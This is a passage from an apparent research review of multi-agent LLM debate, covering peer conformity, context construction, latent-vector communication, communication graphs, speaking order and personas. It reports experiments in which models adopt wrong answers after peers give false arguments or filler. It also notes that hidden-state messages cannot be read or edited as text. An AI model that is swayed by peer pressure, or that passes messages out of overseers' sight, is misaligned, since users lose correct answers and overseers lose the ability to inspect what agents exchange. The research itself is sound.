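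On the disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers without peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Seeing peers' answers lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.83%. The published counts imply that, among the pairs that were stable without peers, about 22% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 39% of Qwen3-Plus's adopted a peer's answer. Corrections and subversions almost cancelled out, with 40 corrections and 39 subversions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39 and 37 for Qwen3-Plus.

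Another experiment tested which features of a peer's message persuade an agent. Each context included one peer with a wrong answer and a statement that the agent's own previous answer had been the correct one. Only the peer's message varied. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer across 500 cases.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
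| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer and generic filler | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer and a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The filler contained nothing about the problem itself, only text such as an assurance that the option fits the overall context of the question. GPT-4o followed filler more often than a bare claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed it less often. A false argument about the actual question persuaded all three models most. Including a peer's reasoning therefore makes wrong answers more persuasive as well as correct ones, though the newer models were harder to mislead.

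The absolute rates don't describe ordinary debates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had looked susceptible. In 193 of the 500 cases, the supposedly new wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given, so adopting it meant returning to its earlier answer. The messages also differed in length. A broader test covered 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly and then saw three peers support a wrong answer and one support the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its answer 5.05% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.91%.

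### Full text or a summary

When Du and colleagues ran debates with larger groups, the agents' responses no longer fit in the context window. For debates with five or more agents, they had ChatGPT condense the other agents' responses into one text and gave that to each agent. They found that summaries improved performance compared with the full responses, but they show this only in a plot and give no numbers in the text.

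Shorter contexts may explain this, since the models handled long ones poorly. But the summariser is also a model, and it can do some of the agents' work. If it writes that most agents reached 160 and one made a sign error, it has already counted votes and checked a calculation. Asking the summariser for its own answer and scoring it would show how much of the gain comes from this extra work.

A summary can leave out the useful part of a response. In the treasure-chest problem, agent 1 first improved by adopting the count of 140 rubies from agent 2's solution. A summary that kept only the totals, 225 and 595, would have omitted that count. Motger and colleagues conclude that summaries can cut costs substantially with competitive accuracy, but can lose critical details. When an answer depends on one decisive step, full text from fewer peers may be a better use of the same number of tokens.

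### Labels, order and confidence scores

An agent's context usually labels which response is its own and which come from peers. Choi and colleagues measured how much these labels matter in debates where each of five agents reads one peer's response. They considered only cases where the agent and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is the share of those cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own.

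Four open-weight models mostly conformed more than they persisted, although Mistral-7B did the reverse on GSM8K. When the researchers removed the labels, so that an agent saw two unattributed responses, the gap between conformity and obstinacy fell from 0.608 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Their model of this behaviour gives every possible answer a weight, and an agent chooses answers in proportion to these weights. Reading a response adds to the weight of its answer: $w_{\text{self}}$ if the response is the agent's own and $w_{\text{peer}}$ if it comes from the peer. After a disagreement,

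$$\text{conformity} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} + w_{\text{peer}}}{S}, \qquad \text{obstinacy} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{self}}}{S},$$

where each *α* is the weight that an answer had before reading and *S* is the sum of all the weights afterwards. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on its peer's. If it adds 1 for itself and 5 for the peer, conformity is 9/16 and obstinacy 7/16, so it usually drops the answer that it had better reason to keep. If it adds 3 for each, the two figures swap.

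When the agents are copies of one model, removing the labels almost guarantees a gap close to zero, because an agent then has no indication of which response it wrote. The experiment shows convincingly that the labels caused the deference, but not that agents choose the right answer more often without them. Removing the labels also can't help when both responses contain the same mistake.

Hao and colleagues call peers "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on, which hides their identities and prevents a model from deferring to a famous name in a mixed team. This is a weaker measure than the one Choi and colleagues use, because it keeps the distinction between "your answer" and "other agents' answers" that they removed.

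Peer order seems to matter little when the context holds only answers. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the peers on GPQA-Diamond, the share of stable agents that adopted a peer's answer fell from 29.15% to 27.22%, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. But four letters are a weak test of order effects. With several long responses, an agent that attends mainly to recent text could favour whichever peer comes last. Shuffling the peers separately for each agent and round takes negligible compute and prevents the same peer from always coming last.

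Some designs attach a confidence score to each message so that agents can give more weight to confident peers. ReConcile, a system in the review by Motger and colleagues, also uses these scores to weight the final vote. This works only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In round 0 of Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.45 out of 100 when it was right and 97.20 when it was wrong. The model's probability for its answer token differed slightly more, at 91.7% and 87.1%, but the spread within each group was several times larger than the difference, so scores like these are almost no help in deciding which peer to believe.

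### Leaving out similar or weak responses

If several peers make the same mistake, every agent reads that mistake several times. Estornell and Liu constructed sets of 11 responses and found that a model was more likely to give an answer the more often it appeared in the set. They proposed two filters. Diversity pruning keeps the *k* responses that differ most from one another, and quality pruning keeps the *k* most relevant to the question.

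Both filters are meant to compare the ideas behind the texts. The program approximates this by turning each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the distances between embeddings. Embeddings capture topic and phrasing better than correctness, so a fluent wrong answer can pass as high quality. They work especially badly for arithmetic, where any two calculations have similar embeddings.

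The full method has three steps. Quality pruning removes half of all responses so far, and diversity pruning reduces the rest to as many as there are agents. In the third step, a model lists the errors in each remaining response and rewrites it with as few changes as possible. In debates with six agents and ten rounds, the full method usually beat or matched plain debate. It raised GPT-3.5 from 74% to 79% on MMLU and Llama-3-8B from 33% to 48% on arithmetic.

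Pruning does not account for most of the improvement. Estornell and Liu also tested each step alone, with four models on four benchmarks. Diversity pruning alone scored below plain debate in 13 of the 16 cases, and quality pruning alone did so in 12. Many of these differences are small, but diversity pruning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 65% to 58%. Rewriting alone beat plain debate in 11 cases and raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic to 49%. Estornell and Liu say they designed the steps to complement one another.

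Pruning may hurt because dropping similar responses also hides how many peers support each answer, and Hao and colleagues' experiment with constructed answers showed that agents respond strongly to those counts. Hiding the counts helps when the majority shares a misconception. But when the majority is right, which is more common on questions the model can handle, pruning gives a minority mistake more weight than its share of the votes. A program could keep the tally and drop only the repeated arguments, for example by writing "three agents chose C" above one representative explanation.

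### Exchange without words

When a model writes a token, it discards everything else that its probability distribution contained. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, give the example of a model that writes "9" where "6" was correct, although it had also given "6" some probability. A peer that reads the text sees only the 9. Their method, CIPHER, passes on a blend. Every token *w* has an embedding $e_w$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and CIPHER replaces the sampled token with the average embedding

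$$\bar{e} = \sum_w p(w)\, e_w,$$

weighted by the probabilities. The model feeds this average back into itself to continue its response, and the other agents receive the whole sequence of averages in place of words.

Pham and colleagues compared CIPHER with ordinary debate on five reasoning datasets, mainly with LLaMA2-70B, and report gains of 0.5–5.0%. They tuned the temperatures for both methods. The larger test sets had 200 questions, so one question accounts for half a percentage point on those sets. CIPHER's agents must share a tokenizer, the fixed list of tokens into which a model divides text.

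People can still get a rough transcript by replacing each average with the token whose embedding is closest, but this loses the information that the method adds. In the example, the transcript would probably show "9" and omit the share of "6" that the other agents received.

*Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* keeps the words and sends something alongside them. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. The program records how this vector changes from one generated token to the next:

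$$s_i = h_i - h_{i-1}.$$

When another agent reads token *i*, the program adds $s_i$ to the reader's hidden state at the same layer. The program uses differences between hidden states because raw states also reflect the writer's prompt and role, and raw states scored lower in an ablation. It does this at only one to three layers because doing it at every layer made the model much worse.

The table gives mean individual accuracy in its two-agent debates, averaged over three runs, on GSM8K and on the formal-logic questions of MMLU.

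| Model | Task | Text | CIPHER | Text with state changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.6% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Formal logic | 47.6% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.3% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal logic | 38.9% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Formal logic | 60.9% | 56.8% | 65.7% |

State changes helped in every row, by about a point or less on the easy word problems and by three to five points on logic. CIPHER did worse than plain text in five of the six rows, which contradicts the original results. The comparison may be unfair to CIPHER, which draws no random tokens, so two copies with the same prompt and temperature produce identical responses. Pham and colleagues avoided this by tuning the debaters' temperatures. In the newer experiments, CIPHER's formal-logic score for Qwen2.5-7B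 is exactly 48.81% whether the agents revise once or four times, as one would expect if the two agents were duplicates.

Both methods need access to a model's internals, which rules out models available only through a text interface. State changes also require all agents to run on the same model, and the program has to move far more data than the text alone.

The transcript of a debate with state changes contains every word but not the vectors, which cannot be translated into words. The same sentence sent with different vectors can lead to a different reply, so editing or shortening a peer's text, as every other method in this section does, is no longer enough to control what the reader receives. A researcher who deletes a sentence to test its influence has to delete its vectors as well, and even then the vectors attached to later sentences may carry traces of it.

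## Choosing who reads whom and in what order

The context builder *B* arranges the responses that the program passes to it. The topology determines whose responses each agent reads, and the schedule determines whether they come from the previous round or the current one.

### Common graphs

The topology is a directed graph with a node for each agent and an edge from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *i* reads *j*. The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the agents that *i* reads. Agent *i* can read *j* even if *j* never reads *i*.

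In a full graph of six agents, each agent reads the other five, which makes 30 arrows. In a ring, each agent reads its two neighbours, or only the one before it if the ring runs one way. A chain is a one-way ring with one link missing, so agent 2 reads agent 1, agent 3 reads agent 2, and agent 1 reads no other agent. In a star, the agent at the hub reads all the others, and they read only the hub.

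A grouped debate splits the agents into teams, such as two teams of three, and each agent reads the outputs of all its teammates. Some designs let the teams exchange summaries at the end of a stage. A layered graph arranges the agents in layers, and each layer after the first reads the outputs of the one before it. The layers often have different tasks.

Of the 151 approaches that Motger and colleagues counted, 72.2% use full connection, 23.2% use a structured graph such as a ring, chain or star, and 3.3% use groups. In 88.7% of the approaches, the graph stays fixed for the whole debate. The 72.2% figure overstates how often researchers chose full connection over an alternative, because it includes two-agent debates, which have almost no other option. Even with three agents, a two-way ring is identical to full connection.

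### How quickly a response spreads

Suppose six agents sit in a two-way ring and only agent 1 produces the correct answer in round 0. Agents 2 and 6 read it in the first revision round. It can reach agents 3 and 5 in the second round and agent 4 in the third. Under full connection, all five peers read it in the first round. In general, the number of revision rounds before a response can reach another agent equals the number of arrows on the shortest path to that agent.

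The table compares six-agent graphs, assuming 400-token responses and agents that also reread their own last response.

| Graph | Revision rounds until any response can reach everyone | Tokens read per round |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 14,400 |
| Star | 2 | 6,400 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 7,200 |
| One-way ring | 5 | 4,800 |
| One-way chain | 5 for agent 1's response, never for the others' | 4,400 |
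| Two separate teams of three | never | 7,200 |

A two-way ring uses fewer reading tokens per round than full connection, but more in total to get every agent's answer to all the others. The ring needs three rounds and 21,600 tokens to do this, while full connection needs one round and 14,400 tokens.

Agent 4 also never sees agent 1's words. It reads what agents 3 and 5 wrote after reading agents 2 and 6, so the right answer has to be convincing at every step. If each reading independently convinces the reader with probability 0.7, the answer reaches agent 4 along a given side of the ring with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and along at least one side in three rounds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.343)² = 0.57. Under full connection, the probability is 0.7 in one round. A persuasive mistake also spreads more slowly around the ring, for the same reason.

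When information spreads slowly, some agents' answers also stay independent for longer. After one revision round on the ring, agent 1 has drawn on the opening responses of agents 6, 1 and 2, and agent 4 has drawn on those of agents 3, 4 and 5. The two sets don't overlap, so the two agents' answers are still independent given the question. Under full connection, every agent has drawn on all six opening responses after one round.

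### Fixed sparse graphs in 2024

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, tested whether agents perform worse when they read fewer peers. They ran six copies of GPT-3.5 on fixed graphs in which every agent read the same number of peers, either five, four, three or two. The two-peer graph was a two-way ring. Each task had 100 questions, and a majority vote decided each answer.

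Most of the variation between runs came from the opening responses, so the team generated one set and reused it for every graph. Differences between graphs therefore can't come from different openings. However, the reported spreads leave out that source of variation, and another set of openings could rank the graphs differently.

| Peers each agent reads | Algebra problems | GSM8K | Input tokens saved (algebra, GSM8K) |
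|---|---|---|---|
| None, vote only | 60.0% | 80.0% | – |
| 5 | 64.0 ± 1.4% | 84.5 ± 1.5% | baseline |
| 4 | 67.5 ± 2.0% | 83.5 ± 0.5% | 14.6%, 12.7% |
| 3 | 63.0 ± 1.8% | 86.5 ± 1.5% | 29.2%, 29.1% |
| 2 | 66.0 ± 2.3% | 84.5 ± 0.8% | 41.5%, 43.6% |

Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily as the graph gets sparser, and the best graph differs between the two tasks. The safest reading is that the ring did about as well as full connection with much less input. Results were similar on visual mathematics and on labelling people's preferences between chatbot replies. They were also similar on GSM8K when each agent saw each peer with a probability that matched the fixed graph's density.

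To explain why reading fewer peer solutions did no harm, Li and colleagues took three GSM8K questions, built contexts with two to five peer solutions, varied the share of correct ones and sampled an agent's answer 100 times. More solutions helped on easier questions, where most were right, but misled the agent on harder questions, where most were wrong. A sparse graph gives up some of the benefit on easier questions and avoids some of the harm on harder ones, so the average over a test set can stay level while results on individual questions change a lot. Three questions are thin evidence for this account, though it fits the strong effect of peer counts that Hao and colleagues later measured.

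The second explanation is that sparse teams took longer to agree. Once all agents gave the same answer, they hardly ever changed it, so teams that agreed later had more rounds in which answers could still change. Slower spread of answers alone would cause this delay.

Position matters more when the agents differ. Li and colleagues tested this on a task where agents label the less harmful of two dialogues, placing one GPT-3.5 agent among five copies of Mistral-7B, which is weaker on the task. In a star layout, accuracy averaged over the debate rounds was 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the hub and 65.8% with it on the rim, while a vote without exchange scored 64.0%. The stronger model sharply raised the others' accuracy within one revision round when it was at the hub, but its answer took two rounds to spread from the rim because it had to pass through a weaker agent first. The gap is small, and a designer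 can use it only by knowing beforehand which model is stronger.

### Graphs that change during the debate

Several newer methods redraw the graph every round, using signals about which exchanges might help.

CortexDebate, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *CortexDebate*, scores each possible link from agent *i* to agent *j* with a formula borrowed from management consulting:

$$W_{i \to j} = \frac{C \times R \times I}{S}.$$

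*C* estimates the ability of agent *i*'s model from its parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on. *R* is agent *i*'s average confidence in its own answers so far. *I* measures how much the two agents' responses have differed in wording, and *S* counts the exchanges that agent *i* has missed. Each reader keeps the incoming links whose weight is at least their average. If a reader's four links have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the reader keeps only the last two. As printed, the formula divides by zero in the first revision round, when no agent has missed an exchange, so the code must handle that round differently.

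Sun and colleagues tested five different open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of eight datasets. On MMLU-Pro, CortexDebate scored 59.33%, compared with 48.67% for a fixed neighbour graph. Averaged over all eight datasets, it scored 69.41%, compared with 62.72% for a plain sparse graph and 60.49% for a full graph. CortexDebate's contexts were also shorter than those of the other debate methods, so longer inputs do not explain its higher scores.

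However, the comparisons do not hold the number of links equal, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from choosing good links and how much from having fewer. The most useful evidence on this point is a comparison that keeps the graph sparse and changes only the scoring rule. With weights based on the agents' confidence alone, the average was 62.13%, slightly below that of the plain sparse graph.

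The agents also improved individually. On the competition-mathematics set MATH, the five models' published accuracies average 54.8% with CortexDebate and 49.2% with full connection. Participation was uneven, with the Qwen model averaging 11.53 exchanges and the Gemma model 5.46. The formula adds to this imbalance because missing an exchange raises *S*, which makes an agent more likely to miss the next one.

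Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, do nearly the opposite and hold back agents that have already persuaded many others. Their method keeps the shape of the graph fixed and changes which agent sits where. Each of five agents always receives critiques from two peers. Before every revision round, a program compares possible seatings *E* by the score

$$S(E) = \alpha_T\, T(E) - \alpha_I\, I(E) - \alpha_L\, L(E).$$

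*T* is the share of links that run from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. *I* is larger when the senders' earlier critiques have been accepted more, and *L* is larger when the senders are unsure of their own answers. The *α*s are fixed weights. The program then picks a seating at random, with high-scoring seatings much more likely to be picked. The method needs no training.

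In the published results, PEAR averages 74.8% across six models and four benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for peers drawn at random, 69.0% for full connection and 67.9% for a ring. PEAR's 5.7-point gain over random peers came with the same number of links and about the same number of tokens, though this comparison is with a random graph rather than a fixed one. In PEAR, 67.6% of links joined agents with different answers, compared with 43–50% in the other methods.

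Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives PEAR's average as 70.1%, and an ablation on three of the models gives 65.7% for the full method where the main results average 69.5%. The method also relies on self-reported confidence, and Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues ask agents for a score from 1 to 5 and tell them to reserve 5 for fully verified solutions, which may better separate right answers from wrong ones.

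Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUMAD*, train a small neural network to control the links. The network never sees the text of the debate. For every pair of agents, its input is a single number,

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \lambda \cos(e_i, e_j) + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j],$$

which mixes the similarity of the embeddings *e* of the agents' reasoning with whether their answers *a* match. The network outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each link. A weight above 0.40 puts the label "Critical" on the peer's response, one above 0.25 "Reference" and one above 0.10 "Background". The program hides anything lower.

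The network also weights each agent's link to itself. If that weight exceeds the average weight of the agent's incoming links, the agent skips the round and repeats its last response. Training rewards accuracy, agreement and low token use.

In a printed example, six agents are asked what people use as a guide on the way to school. At first, four choose a road map and two choose the correct answer, a mental map. By the third revision round, five choose the mental map. The controller lets every agent skip the fourth round, so that round uses no tokens. The fifth round uses 2,339 tokens, and no agent changes its answer.

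Wang, Lin and colleagues report token savings of over 80% with better accuracy than several debate baselines, and the controller kept working on GSM8K and the science questions of GPQA after training only on MMLU. They summarise the trade-off as tokens per percentage point of accuracy, which on GSM8K is 121 for RUMAD and 354 for the next best method, a grouped debate. But this ratio favours any method that uses few tokens. A single agent that scores 80% with a 400-token response would need only 5 tokens per point. Skipped turns also save tokens however well the controller chooses peers, so the reported saving can't show that its links are better than a fixed graph's for the same number of tokens.

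### A comparison at equal cost

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies only the rule for choosing which peers each model reads, and holds compute constant. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini each read two peers per round for 13 revision rounds, with the same prompts and final vote under every rule. The accuracies are averages over five benchmarks.

| Rule for choosing two peers | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
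|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour, one random peer | 77.07% | 57,520 |
| Two random peers | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Preset switch between graph types | 75.73% | 57,390 |
| Random switching between graph types | 75.86% | 57,500 |
| Graph type chosen by current disagreement | 76.53% | 57,320 |
| Links learned on separate questions | 76.27% | 57,590 |

The best and worst rules for choosing peers are 1.34 points apart, and results on single benchmarks often varied by more than that between runs. On three tasks with four models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, neither the ring nor the disagreement rule had a detectable advantage over random peers. Stopping early changed the amount of computation far more than the choice of peers.

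This result casts doubt on elaborate routing but does not refute PEAR. The disagreement rule selects a type of graph for the whole team, whereas PEAR pairs individual agents, matching a confident one with an unsure one that disagrees with it. The learned links had few lasting differences between agents to draw on, because copies of one model are interchangeable and "agent 3" on one question has no connection to "agent 3" on the next. Thirteen rounds are also enough for information to reach every agent in any of these graphs. On a two-way ring of eight, no two agents are more than four steps apart, so early differences in how information spread could have disappeared by the final vote.

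If accuracy is the only goal, having each agent read two random peers per round is a sensible starting point. A more complicated rule is worth using only if it is more accurate with the same number of links.

### Simultaneous rounds and speaking in turn

The same graph can run on different schedules. Motger and colleagues found that agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of approaches, take turns in 42.4%, and combine the two in 8.0%. In mixed schedules, agents typically work independently first, then refine or criticise the results in turn.

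The original update equation describes simultaneous rounds. When agents speak in turn, a later speaker can read what earlier speakers have just written. If they speak in the order 1, …, *N*, the update becomes

$$z_i^t \sim p_i\Big(\,\cdot \;\Big|\; r_i,\ B\big(x,\ z_i^{t-1},\ (z_j^{t})_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i),\, j<i},\ (z_j^{t-1})_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i),\, j>i}\big)\Big).$$

In each round, the first speaker reads only responses from earlier rounds, and if every agent reads all the others, the last speaker reads only responses from the current round. Some designs drop the earlier rounds' responses, so the first speaker reads no peer responses.

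When agents speak in turn, information spreads faster along the speaking order. On a one-way ring of six agents, a new response from agent 1 can influence agents 2 to 6 within a single round, whereas simultaneous updates would need five rounds. But each round takes longer, since it lasts for the sum of all six response times instead of about the time of the slowest response.

If agents also speak in turn in round 0, only the first answer is independent, and the first speaker can anchor the rest. Suppose each of three agents is right 60% of the time when it works alone, and each later speaker copies the first answer half the time and works alone otherwise. If the first speaker is right, each of the others is right 80% of the time, and the majority is right 96% of the time. If the first speaker is wrong, each of the others is right 30% of the time, and the majority is right 9% of the time.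 Mean individual accuracy is still 60%, so it would not reveal the anchoring, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 64.8% with independent answers to 61.2%.

Motger and colleagues note that researchers seldom treat speaking order as an experimental variable. Shuffling the order each round stops one agent from always going first, but the answer of whichever agent does go first still carries extra weight.

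Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared two schedules. Over two rounds, three different models discussed each of 20 economic events and forecast its effect on inflation, with five random seeds per event. Agents read only the current round's earlier speakers under one schedule and only the previous round under the other. The program shuffled the speaking order under both.

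Agents mentioned and took a stance on a peer 3.8 percentage points more often when they read the current round, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.07). Neither the variety of their vocabulary nor the narrowing of their forecasts differed significantly. The study did not measure forecast accuracy. Its measure of narrowing starts from the first round, when only agents that read the current round can respond to peers, so it could miss convergence that happens in that round.

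Under a third schedule, a judge model ranked the agents after the first round, tended to let the higher-ranked ones speak earlier, and silenced the lowest-ranked. Forecasts narrowed significantly more than under either of the other schedules. Silencing may account for part of this, since a silenced agent can't disagree.

### What "Can LLM Agents Really Debate?" tested

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied six factors, including "debate order", by which they mean the sequence in which agents discuss the characters in a puzzle. Some of these characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some do either. The agents take turns to speak, but the experiment does not compare who speaks first, so it does not test anchoring.

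The standard team had three models of different strength: gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each agent first independently assigned a role to every character. The team then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent revised its whole solution. The researchers changed one factor at a time and ran 100 puzzles per configuration.

In a regression over 745 observations, keeping the same discussion order was associated with a 3.5 percentage point increase in the share of characters that the team finally identified correctly, with a standard error of 1.9 points. This is not significant, though the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 7 points. Visible confidence scores and a second pass through the characters had smaller coefficients, which were also not significant.

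Initial accuracy was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.600. Initial disagreement with no clear majority was associated with a gain of 8.5 points. Each extra agent was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, but the researchers enlarged the team by adding the strongest available model, so this figure reflects both team size and model ability. Accuracy was lower on larger puzzles.

Over the debates, the share of four-character puzzles that agents solved completely rose from 35.33% to 77.11%. The experiment had no reflection control, so the results can't show how much of this gain came from peers and how much from solving the puzzle again after every discussion.

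The study provides clearer evidence about majorities. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer over 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash recovered in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in the standard team recovered in 3.6%. The choice of which peers an agent reads therefore matters mainly because it determines how many of them share the same error, which a sparse graph also changes.

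### A setup for studying the exchange itself

To study how agents use each other's responses, researchers need to know which texts could have caused an agent to change its response. When the graph is fixed and rounds are simultaneous, the graph and the round number are enough to identify all of these texts.

If a researcher replaces agent 1's opening response in the two-way ring with a prepared wrong solution, only agent 1 and its neighbours, agents 2 and 6, can react to it in the first revision round. Agents 3, 4 and 5 have read other peers' responses but not this one, so they show how often answers change without it. The solution can first affect agents 3 and 5 in the second round, and agent 4 in the third. Under full connection, all six agents would have the solution in their contexts at once, so the researcher would need a second run without it for comparison. If the agents spoke in turn,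 the solution could influence several of them within one round, by more than one route.

Measuring how reading a peer affects an agent is harder when the graph adapts to the debate. PEAR sends confident dissent to unsure agents, which are probably more likely to change their answers whatever they read. Comparing agents that received dissent with agents that did not would then exaggerate the effect of reading it. Drawing peers at random, without regard to anyone's answers, avoids this because chance determines which agents read a correct peer. The program has to save the graph for every round, since who reads whom keeps changing.

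A ring is useful for studying how an answer spreads from agent to agent, but an agent that reads only two peers never sees five peers agree on a different answer. Full connection with simultaneous rounds is better for measuring how agents respond to a large majority, or for comparing results with most published debates.

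## Giving agents roles, positions and a tone

The topology determines which responses reach an agent, and the role prompt $r_i$ affects what the agent does with them. A role prompt can give an agent a background or expertise, a position to defend, or a manner of arguing. Motger and colleagues divide personas in much the same way. In 53.6% of the approaches they counted, agents have no persona beyond the task prompt. In 28.5%, designers write the personas in advance, and in 17.9%, a program generates them for each task.

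### What a role prompt can set

A prompt can give an agent a background in a single sentence. *More Is Not More* (2026), which measures the diversity of opinions in simulated discussions, uses "You are an elementary school teacher." Longer prompts also describe how the agent should work. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), one agent is a "rigorous mathematician" that must state its assumptions and justify each step, and another is an "innovative problem solver" that must look for patterns and compare several approaches.

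A position determines what an agent argues for, regardless of how it would have answered without the prompt. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) give one debater the prompt "You are negative side. You disagree with the affirmative side's points."

A prompt can set an agent's tone without assigning it a position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) uses a friendly instruction that begins "Approach this debate looking for common ground" and a hostile one that asks the agent to "stress-test every position, including your own".

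All of these are text, so they belong to the right of the bar in the update equation. If the role prompt can change from round to round, the equation becomes

$$z_i^t \sim p_i\Big(\,\cdot \;\Big|\; r_i^t,\ B\big(x,\ z_i^{t-1},\ (z_j^{t-1})_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\big)\Big), \qquad r_i^t = (\text{background}_i,\ \text{position}_i,\ \text{manner}_i^t).$$

An agent's background normally applies from round 0, but its manner can start in the first revision round so that it does not affect the opening answers.

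Using a different model replaces $p_i$ itself. Prompting a model to act as a doctor may change which medical facts appear in its response, but it doesn't add medical facts to the model. Du and colleagues tested different models separately from personas by having ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and they solved 17 by debating. According to Motger and colleagues, 27.8% of approaches mix models within a debate. Mixed-model groups also have their own failures, and researchers can't separate the effects of models and personas if they change both together.

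### Early results with personas, stubbornness and opposed sides

Du and colleagues also instructed three copies of one model to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. On 100 questions, that is about three more correct answers, and the standard error of the lower figure alone is 4.6 points. The personas were in place from the start, so even a real gain could have come from better opening answers rather than from the debate.

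They got clearer results from changing a few words in the revision request. One version asked for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents", and the other asked agents to use those opinions "as additional advice". The second wording made agents more "stubborn" about keeping their own solutions. They took longer to agree, and their final answers were more accurate. The delay may have helped for the same reason as in the sparse graphs of Li and colleagues.

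Liang and colleagues assigned opposite sides because they thought that a single model, once it has settled on an answer, rarely produces a new idea when it reviews its own work. In their design, an affirmative debater answers first and a negative debater disagrees. A judge then either picks a solution or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds. All agents ran at temperature zero, so copies of the same model differed only in their prompts and in what they had read.

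A test of the design used 200 arithmetic questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down at 3 m/s, and the debaters must find her average speed. The affirmative debater averaged the two speeds and answered 2 m/s. The negative debater first objected that the distance was unknown, which is true but doesn't matter. In its next turn, it divided the total distance by the total time and got the correct answer, 1.5 m/s.

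GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 26.0% of these questions correctly in a single attempt, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with the debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. The choice of questions favours the design, because the first answer is wrong about three times in four and it is therefore usually correct to reject it, as the agents are instructed to do. On GSM8K, where the first answer is usually right, the debate raised accuracy by less, from 70.2% with a single chain of reasoning to 73.8%.

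More disagreement did not always help. Liang and colleagues compared four instructions for debates on translating ambiguous Chinese words, ranging from agreement on every point to disagreement on every point. The instruction to disagree on every point made debaters disagree 98.8% of the time, but it led to lower scores than the default instruction, which was only that they did not have to agree fully.

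The judge also favoured the negative side. With GPT-4 in all three roles, it chose the negative debater 124 times and the affirmative one 67 times, with nine ties. The negative debater always spoke second, so the judge may have preferred either its arguments or the more recent speaker. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the count was 104 to 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether personas change the reasoning

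A persona may change how an agent writes without changing how it solves a problem. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B detailed identities, including a mathematics professor, a theoretical physicist and a data scientist, and tested them on competition mathematics. Before the agents saw one another's answers, those with varied personas were slightly more accurate than samples with a single persona. Revision may then have worked less well, possibly because agents with different personas were less likely to adopt one another's answers.

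Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the largest of these tests, on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They wrote 50 deliberately unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how different each possible team of three was. For every model, a program computed a vector for each persona description from the model's own internal states. It then collected the cosine similarities between the three vectors in a matrix *S* and took its determinant. If all three pairs have the same similarity *c*, then

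$$\det S = (1-c)^2(1+2c),$$

which is 0.028 for *c* = 0.9 and 0.5 for *c* = 0.5. Identical personas would score 0. The program searched all 19,600 possible trios for the most similar and the most varied. The table shows how each kind of team changed accuracy compared with a debate without personas, averaged over the models.

| Test | Debate without personas | Most varied personas | Nearly identical personas |
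|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | −2.7 points | −4.3 points |
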